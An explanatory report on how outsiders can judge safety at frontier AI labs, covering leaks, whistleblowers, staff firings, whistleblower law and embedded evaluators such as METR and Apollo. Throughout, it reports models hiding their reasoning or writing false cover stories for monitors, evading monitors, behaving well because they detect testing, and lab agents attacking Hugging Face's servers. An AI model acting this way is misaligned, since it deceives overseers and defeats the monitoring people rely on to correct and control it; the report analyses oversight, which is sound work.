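Axios published another report on November 24, about models that outsiders could not test. Mills (2026), in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the labs, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

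The sources also said that recent models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

A serious debate was very likely taking place at both companies, because two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented the same argument, and many of them risked their jobs by talking. The report is also good evidence that both labs had much stronger models than the public could use, though this was already fairly clear because both had recently announced major mathematical results from unreleased models.

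Mills's account is much weaker evidence of how the models behaved. Mills gave no transcripts, failure rates or model names. Readers can't tell whether a model wrote a cover story in one run out of ten or one in a million, or whether researchers had set up the test to provoke it. For the British test of Mythos 5, by contrast, outsiders know that 9 of 43 runs went wrong and what safeguards were missing, so they can argue about what the result means.

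The number of sources doesn't solve this problem, because many of them may be describing the same alarming test. Some of Mills's sources were outside the two companies and may have heard everything secondhand. The number also doesn't show how common the fears were, because staff who were content with the company's plans had less reason to contact a reporter.

The headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release," but some of the insiders in the article thought the problem was fixable. People who want AI development to slow down would welcome such a headline, and investors might too, because they could read it as proof that the labs had built something extraordinary.

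Both companies replied, and neither denied that the debate existed. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the company said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

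These replies are moderately good evidence that the report was right about the mood inside the labs, since a company with a contented staff would probably have said so, but they don't confirm the specific behavior. Anthropic's answer also raises a problem for employees who hope to make a model safe by not selling it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a model that the company had never planned to release did most of the work.

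Official documents provide some support for the sources' concerns. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. It kept the estimate at "low" in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI had admitted that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors in some tests. But these findings concern models the labs chose to release, and the people who spoke to Axios were worried about stronger ones.

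Based on the report, a policymaker could reasonably ask the labs for test results on their internal models, and little would be lost if the sources turned out to be exaggerating. But the report would be a poor basis for estimating how likely a model is to escape, because it contains no numbers to start from.

### What leaks cost

Leaks contribute to hype, even when they are accurate. Axios describes how, after an employee posted about a different product, people used numerology to guess when OpenAI would release Astra. This is harmless fun for most of them, but a rumor about a powerful new model can also influence investors, particularly now that they can buy Anthropic's shares. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to dismiss a real warning as another rumor.

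Leaks that expose secrets can do lasting damage. Within hours of the Claude Code leak, people had copied the code across the internet, so Anthropic could not take it back. Competitors could study how the tool worked, and attackers could look for weaknesses. The leak would have been far worse if it had included the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let someone run a copy of Claude.

Small pieces of information can also help an intruder. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorized people got into Mythos partly by using information from a data breach. Anthropic had restricted access to the model because of its hacking abilities, and the public gained very little from the intrusion.

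Labs also respond to leaks and spying by telling their staff less. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents." While o1 was in development, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the Strawberry tent before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI was reportedly more worried about foreign espionage than about the press, but the rules also make leaking harder.

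They also make the remaining leaks less reliable, because the average employee knows less about other teams' work and relies more on gossip. Fewer people can notice when something is wrong, too. OpenAI already had this problem in 2026, when several teams had each seen part of what its agents were doing, but nobody combined their observations in time.

The leaks most valuable to outsiders tend to reveal that something exists, such as a model, an incident or a dispute about safety, while the most harmful ones explain how to build or break into something. Reporters can often reveal that something exists without including those instructions. Reuters did this with Q*, whose methods stayed secret until OpenAI was ready to sell the result.

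## Whistleblowers and staff who resign

Some insiders speak publicly under their own names. In the fall of 2026, the man who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports resigned and criticized the company in a magazine, an Anthropic researcher quit with a public warning, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published their side of the story. The unnamed employees who told Axios that internal models were unsafe to release may know more than any of these people, but readers can more easily assess what a named source says.

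Reporters can ask a named witness follow-up questions, and readers know what job the witness had, and so roughly what the witness could have seen. A witness who speaks out also loses a salary, friendships and perhaps a career in the industry. Accepting these losses is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still misjudge a risk or misunderstand what another team is doing.

Most testimony mixes facts with opinions about risk. If a researcher says the lab gave their team less computing power than it had promised, someone with access to the records can check. Records can't settle the same researcher's claim that the lab is reckless. That claim may be well informed, but it should count as one expert's view, however dramatic the resignation.

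### OpenAI in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would drop the harshest of them, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* While the terms were in force, the silence of former employees was very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

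Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned that month. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute", which Lawfare compares with OpenAI's public pledge to give the team 20 percent of its computing power. His complaint about compute was a factual claim about a specific promise, while his remark that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" was a judgment. Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on long-term AI safety had left. Outsiders could partly check this because many of the departures were public.

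In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and most of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They wanted an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and an independent expert body, and a promise from their companies not to punish staff who went public if that failed.

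OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter was a request for the freedom to disclose things and revealed no incident or test result. Platformer expected readers to interpret it according to what they already believed about AI safety.

### The man who oversaw the safety reports

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the company's risk thresholds, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On October 3, 2026, he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough".

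Robinson's main complaint is about OpenAI's culture. The company releases a model, finds out what goes wrong and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this guarantees periodic failures, and that they get bigger as the models get stronger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices but work at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next". He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

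The essay also contains some facts. The fullest summary is *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet whose style is melodramatic. According to this summary, Robinson wrote that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague who had practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, running a reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without a crash. He also described a second failure, which happened after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had already tightened its safeguards. A monitor raised an alert but did not stop the model, and staff ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

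OpenAI could easily rebut either claim if it were false, by naming a former aviation safety engineer on its staff or publishing the times from its logs. In the reply that Constantin reports, a spokesperson did neither and instead talked about tighter security, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. Companies often avoid arguing with former employees in public, so the reply isn't an admission, but it leaves Robinson's claims unchallenged.

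He criticizes the tests behind the 12 reports, but published accounts of the essay don't mention him saying the reports were wrong. He considers the tests so crude that OpenAI can't be confident a model with good safety scores will behave well in use, partly because the model may notice that someone is testing it. A report can therefore give every score correctly and still be weak evidence of safety. Stein-Perlman reached a similar conclusion by auditing earlier reports from outside, without knowing what the people who prepared them thought.

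The point about tests has support from OpenAI's own documents. 新智元 cites Apollo Research's finding, in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, that the model was so aware of being evaluated, and the time for testing so short, that its good behavior was no proof of alignment. (Nor did Apollo think the tests proved misalignment.)

Robinson raised no concern about the reports' accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, because few people were better placed to know of a false statement in them and he had already given up his job. But he was responsible for those reports, so he would have been partly accusing himself. He also saw only what other teams gave his staff to write up, so his essay is not an audit.

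In the same week, OpenAI canceled the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests, which is some evidence against Robinson's picture of a company that can't slow down. But the cancellation came after a summer of embarrassing incidents and while Congress was watching, so it is little evidence about the three years he was describing.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

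Jacob Coxon researched how to train AI models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 7 he announced his resignation on social media. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that neither of his employers was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In his view, OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they trusted their rivals even less.

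Almost all of this is opinion. In the passages Nolan quotes, Coxon revealed no hidden model or suppressed test. His comparison of the two workplaces has some value because few people have worked in both, but it is one person's impression.

The case was unusual because of how two people who still worked at Anthropic responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

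Hubinger's 10 percent estimate can't be checked, and The News International makes the same point about extinction forecasts generally. But his statement that Anthropic lacks a plan is one of the more credible things anyone at a frontier lab said in 2026. It describes the current state of the work he leads, it reflects badly on him and his employer, and he made it while the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Marks's remark is also worth taking seriously as evidence of whether insiders are frightened, though only a survey of the staff could show whether seniority and worry go together.

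Earlier resignations that year offered even less to check. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety staff with a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" and a plan to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The decision was already public, so readers could judge her objection without inside knowledge.

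### Three dismissals

On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that all three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside the company's procedures and broke the trust its work required, but it never said what the information was. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added eight days later that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

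The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they also published, and in separate posts.

- Korbak had been a contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, and gave no further details.
- Balesni was working on an agreement among several companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable by people. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations.
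- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an IT error, and had reported it within minutes.

The details about Wang and what Balesni was told come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by advocates who help AI whistleblowers and take the researchers' side. They point out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord promising outside evaluation.

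These three say they were not whistleblowers. They say they stayed within their jobs, but OpenAI says they didn't. Both sides agree that the dispute is about who may tell what to whom, so the case depends mostly on facts, but the public has seen none of the documents. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, wrote that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that the type of information was crucial to whether the firings were justified. He is right, because sending an evaluator a training method with commercial value is very different from sending it an embarrassing log.

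METR could help resolve part of this because it presumably has whatever Korbak sent. OpenAI's board could also help by publishing even a general description of the material. Until that happens, outsiders have reason to treat both accounts as tentative, because OpenAI's is vague and the researchers have an obvious reason to present their own conduct well. OpenAI could also have been right about one of the three stories and wrong about the others.

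A similar dispute in 2024 was never clearly resolved. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relays a report that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner later said he had sent the board a memo about weak security, the company had reprimanded him for it, and the document he allegedly leaked contained nothing confidential. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz gives this account and notes that OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

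The firings can change what other employees do, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. The three researchers wrote that the company's messages about their dismissal had already discouraged people from speaking freely. They would naturally think so, but an employee who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are safe will probably have fewer of them, and outsiders will learn less as a result.

The table sorts the main claims from these cases.

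| Speaker | Claim | Fact or opinion | What supports it or could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | His safety team struggled to get computing power | Fact | OpenAI's records, compared with its 20 percent pledge |
| Robinson | He knew no colleague who had kept aircraft or reactors safe | Fact, as far as he knew | Employees' work histories |
| Robinson | A training run continued for two and a half hours after an alert | Fact | OpenAI's logs |
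| Robinson | OpenAI is not careful enough | Opinion | His examples, and the 2026 incidents |
| Coxon | Neither lab is acting responsibly | Opinion | Partial agreement from two Anthropic team leaders |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | Mostly fact | He leads the relevant research |
| Korbak | OpenAI fired him over his contact with METR | Fact | His messages and OpenAI's investigation |

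### What the law protects

None of the laws that deal specifically with AI whistleblowers gives American employees a general right to take their worries to a newspaper.

| Law | Who can report | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the reporter or the problem |
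| EU Whistleblower Directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, serious security weaknesses, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | The employer, federal agencies or Congress |

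SB 53 partly meets the demands of the Right to Warn letter. The largest developers must give covered employees an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, and must tell them each month what has happened to their report. The law also requires these developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An employee who sees a developer ignore its framework therefore has a legal violation to report, even if no other law forbids what the developer is doing.

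SB 53 has large gaps, though. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, so a complaint like Robinson's about a culture of haste would probably not qualify. Robinson's job might have made him a covered employee, but Coxon, who worked on training, might not have been one. The definition excludes contractors, and the reporting channels that SB 53 names do not include private evaluators such as METR. Other California law protects a wider group of employees, but mainly when they report that someone has broken the law.

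European law gives whistleblowers more protection. It covers someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time, usually three months, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But most employees of the leading labs work in the United States, where a right that European courts enforce is of limited help to someone who loses their job.

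Investor protection law may matter more. American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, and in September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares, according to Nolan. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If a lab lied to investors about a dangerous model, its staff could have both legal protection and a financial reason to report it. OpenAI whistleblowers had already complained to the commission in July 2024 that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

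There is little other evidence of how well the new protections work. None of the resignations or dismissals described here is known to have begun with a report to California's attorney general. The attorney general must publish anonymized totals each year starting in 2027, which will at least show whether anyone uses the law.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Economists have better data on business fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. To find the cases, they started with shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous.

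| Who detected the fraud | Share of detections |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies outside financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |

Analysts, short sellers, customers and others accounted for the rest. The auditors and the commission, whose official job was to catch fraud, together found fewer cases than the media and industry regulators did. No group found as many as a fifth of the cases.

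Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility. But under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the US government can receive up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In health care, where such claims are common, employees uncovered 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The reward is the most natural explanation for this gap, though it may not explain all of it, because health care differs from other industries in other ways too.

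AI fits the general pattern well. None of the major agent incidents first became public through a named employee. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its servers, a nonprofit and a news agency exposed the German wiki, and hobbyists found many of the other sites. Anyone who relies only on whistleblowers, or on any other single kind of source, will miss most of what the others find.

The percentages themselves don't carry over. Accounting fraud is illegal, and investigators can eventually establish whether it happened, while much of what worries AI researchers is legal and concerns the future. AI employees also have the opposite financial incentive from those in health care. Nobody pays them for revealing a safety problem that breaks no law, and many hold shares that might lose value if they did. That suggests employees will expose a smaller share of AI problems than of health care fraud,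 unless fear for their own lives makes up for the missing reward. (For some of them it clearly does.)

The study also had to leave out frauds that nobody caught. In later work the same economists estimated that only about one in three corporate frauds comes to light. Fraud detection is an old profession with accounting standards and mandatory audits, so it would be surprising if outsiders caught a larger share of what goes wrong inside AI labs.

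### Reasons to discount what leavers say

Critics on social media suspect that the resignations are an organized campaign for regulation. Robinson gave their suspicion some support by disclosing that he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention. But a private person about to criticize one of the world's most famous companies has good reason to get professional help, and a campaigner can still report the time of an alert correctly. Motive is more likely to affect what a witness leaves out. Someone who wants stricter laws may describe the alert that failed and not mention the 20 that worked, so reporters should ask about those too.

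Critics often question the financial interests of staff who resign. After Robinson's essay, some commenters demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. One joked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. Disclosure is a good idea, though it wouldn't always support the critics. A former employee who still holds shares in the lab is speaking against their own interest. One who has sold everything has less to lose by criticizing the lab, which explains why they can speak now but gives them no reason to lie. A large stake in a competitor would be grounds for suspicion.

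Many witnesses also saw only one part of the company. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist. Robinson's team translated technical work for outsiders. He is therefore a good witness on how OpenAI prepares its safety reports and how much time it allows for them, but a much weaker one on what a future model might do. Coxon, by contrast, knew how labs train models but didn't run their security. Readers can give each of them more credit on the subjects their jobs covered.

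Marshall finds Robinson more reliable than most because Robinson arrived in 2023 skeptical of both the enthusiasts and the doomsayers, and changed his mind after seeing the work. But Marshall also suspects that anyone who spends three years at an AI lab will absorb some of its assumptions, including its ideas about intelligence and rogue behavior. If so, insiders may agree with one another partly because they spend time together. That would make their opinions about extinction less independent than they look, but would affect their reports of particular events less.

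Self-selection is harder to deal with. People who resign in protest are, almost by definition, more worried than people who stay. Suppose 2 percent of a lab's 5,000 employees think it is reckless, and one in 20 of those resigns publicly each year. The public will hear of five resignations a year, even though 98 percent of the staff disagree with the people leaving. If half the staff thought the lab was reckless and the same share of them resigned, there would be 125. A handful of resignations could therefore come from a lab where most staff are content, or from one where most are frightened but don't want to give up their shares.

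People who have not resigned also worry about catastrophe, which helps to separate these possibilities. Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and endorsed much of what Coxon said. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad.

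These groups selected themselves too, since nobody had to sign the letter or answer the survey. An outside organization could get a better answer by sending every employee of a lab the same anonymous questionnaire and publishing the response rate. Besides asking about employees' fears, the organization should ask about facts, such as whether they have seen a manager overrule a safety objection in the past year.

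## Evaluators and officials with access inside the labs

An evaluator who works inside a lab can question its current staff. Between August and October 2026, METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on computing power, staffing and the company's use of its own models, access that ordinary outside testers do not get. But Anthropic supplied the figures, decided which systems METR could use, and had the right to redact METR's report. Inside access therefore falls between self-reporting and independent measurement, and its value depends on the terms of that access.

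Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access inside the labs because testing a finished model comes too late and can't show whether the lab's monitors cover everywhere the model runs or how staff respond to alerts. Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the argument, but the attack on Hugging Face, which followed several warnings inside OpenAI, supports it.

### What the agreements allow

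The table compares Anthropic's October arrangement with METR and the four agreements that OpenAI announced in November.

| Evaluator | Lab | What it may see | What it is assessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal tools, much as the company's own risk assessors use them | The company's risk reports, and how far AI speeds up its research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice |
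| METR | OpenAI | Saved versions of a model from one training run, with transcripts and monitoring records | Misbehavior in that run, including anything OpenAI's monitors missed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, and some internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Problems that arise during training |

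OpenAI's assessors have some freedom to choose their questions within limits set in advance. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and will decide what to look for in that run. Apollo will check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine human control and that models have not tried to do so during internal use.

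Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that a developer make a safety claim and the evaluator try to verify or disprove it. A specific claim can be disproved, unlike a vague assurance. But a lab that helps choose the claims can steer evaluators toward those it expects to pass, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria.

The assessments also differ in length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Both have far more time than the six days METR's investigators had for the Hugging Face case. Transluce can ask for more access during its stay. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and any refusals.

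OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce employees who take part. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, though a lab could use it to keep out a persistent critic.

Evaluators with inside access also depend on employees who are willing to talk. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, points out that about six weeks before announcing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who was METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation.

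### Redactions, delays and money

Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would be unable to silence its new evaluators. That is true of their conclusions but less true of their evidence, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment shows.

OpenAI may also ask for redactions and publication delays. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo knows only from talking to staff, Apollo can say so. This is useful because outsiders usually can't tell when a lab has refused to answer a question.

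Transluce can't publish results about internal models, which are the models the public knows least about. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. That gives someone above OpenAI's managers a chance to act on a bad result, but the committee is still part of the organization under review.

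Neither METR at Anthropic nor Transluce at OpenAI takes payment from the lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. OpenAI will provide Transluce with computing power, equipment and desks.

Anthropic has a very different arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly, although the company believes the money should come from a shared fund or from governments. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture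 is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code.

A month later Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the managers who run a billion-dollar evaluation business might be reluctant to upset their main client.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It studies how models work internally, and OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may help OpenAI find problems it would otherwise miss, which is valuable even if the public hears little about them.

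Many AI safety researchers share Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI's program falls short of what Sam Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI could still keep the promise in later rounds.

### What METR has found so far

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the best example of what inside access can produce. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

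The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

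An outsider could have estimated some of this from public test scores. Working out the cause would have been much harder, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Readers most need inside evidence for findings like these, which are also the hardest for them to check.

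Press coverage left out much of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the statement that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This fairly summarizes the central estimate but omits that it is limited to well-defined tasks.

METR has also criticized Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) found that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR published that review together with an updated one, in which it anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. The critical review did not end this relationship, though one case can't prove that evaluators are free to speak.

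For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's review does not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this information.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

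| Level | What auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's word and look at the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the leading labs |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
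| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's access to Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, because METR's staff can use internal systems themselves and the pace of research concerns the whole company. But the kind of full audit that Brundage and colleagues recommend would also cover misuse, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI, which METR's November reports don't cover.

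Most of OpenAI's agreements are closer to AAL-1. Transluce will look at selected models and tests, and METR will look at a single training run. Apollo's assessment goes further toward AAL-2 because it follows models from training into internal use.

None of them comes near AAL-4. An evaluator on a lab's premises works with the records the lab keeps and chooses to share. For example, METR can search the training run that OpenAI describes as its largest, but would have trouble proving there was no larger one. This matters even if no lab is lying, since OpenAI's own managers did not know everything their agents were doing in June.

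The paper has more than 40 authors, and several of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain if auditing expands. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt the scale, because it rates most of their own past work at the lowest level.

### What system cards reveal about outside assessments

Brundage and colleagues found that labs usually grant private access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The labs can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A system card's description of an outside test may therefore omit details a reader needs to interpret the test, such as whether the tester chose the questions or agreed to leave something out.

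In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes had tested its models. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant." This policy lets OpenAI decide what is relevant, so if a system card reports no finding, readers can't conclude that the testers found nothing.

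Some evaluators now publish the missing context themselves. METR began its report on four labs' internal models with a statement that it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Its report on Anthropic has a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. These statements are short, and labs could easily print them in their system cards.

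### What officials receive

Officials get some information that embedded evaluators may never see, and a good deal that the public doesn't.

| Information | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, under SB 53 | California's emergency services office | Only what the lab publishes elsewhere |
| Reports of serious incidents, under SB 53 | The same office | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
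| Safety reports under the European code of practice | The EU's AI Office | A summary in some cases, or a full version if the lab chooses |
| Models to test before release | Government institutes in the US and Britain | Whatever the lab or institute publishes |

California exempts the SB 53 reports from requests under its public records law. Even the officials who read them have only the lab's summary, as Kwon and Casper pointed out, so METR's staff can see far more of Anthropic than the state can. But California, unlike METR, has legal power over the company, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. In Europe, the AI Office can demand further documents and evaluate a model itself.

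Government institutes can test models directly, and they may have expertise in weapons or hacking that private evaluators lack. When they find a problem, they can warn the lab and the rest of the government without telling the public. This makes sense for a flaw the lab can fix before release, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether an institute found no serious problem or kept one private.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which labs signed with President Trump on September 29, added a promise of outside audits. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to check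 against.

The accord is voluntary and broadly worded. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of keeping it. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators," and either a six-week study of a lab's tests or a full audit of its safety practices could meet that description.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, though the accord's auditors will begin work without one. Their proposal also includes standard contracts that would stop labs from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and labs.

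### The December statement on cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, reported that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

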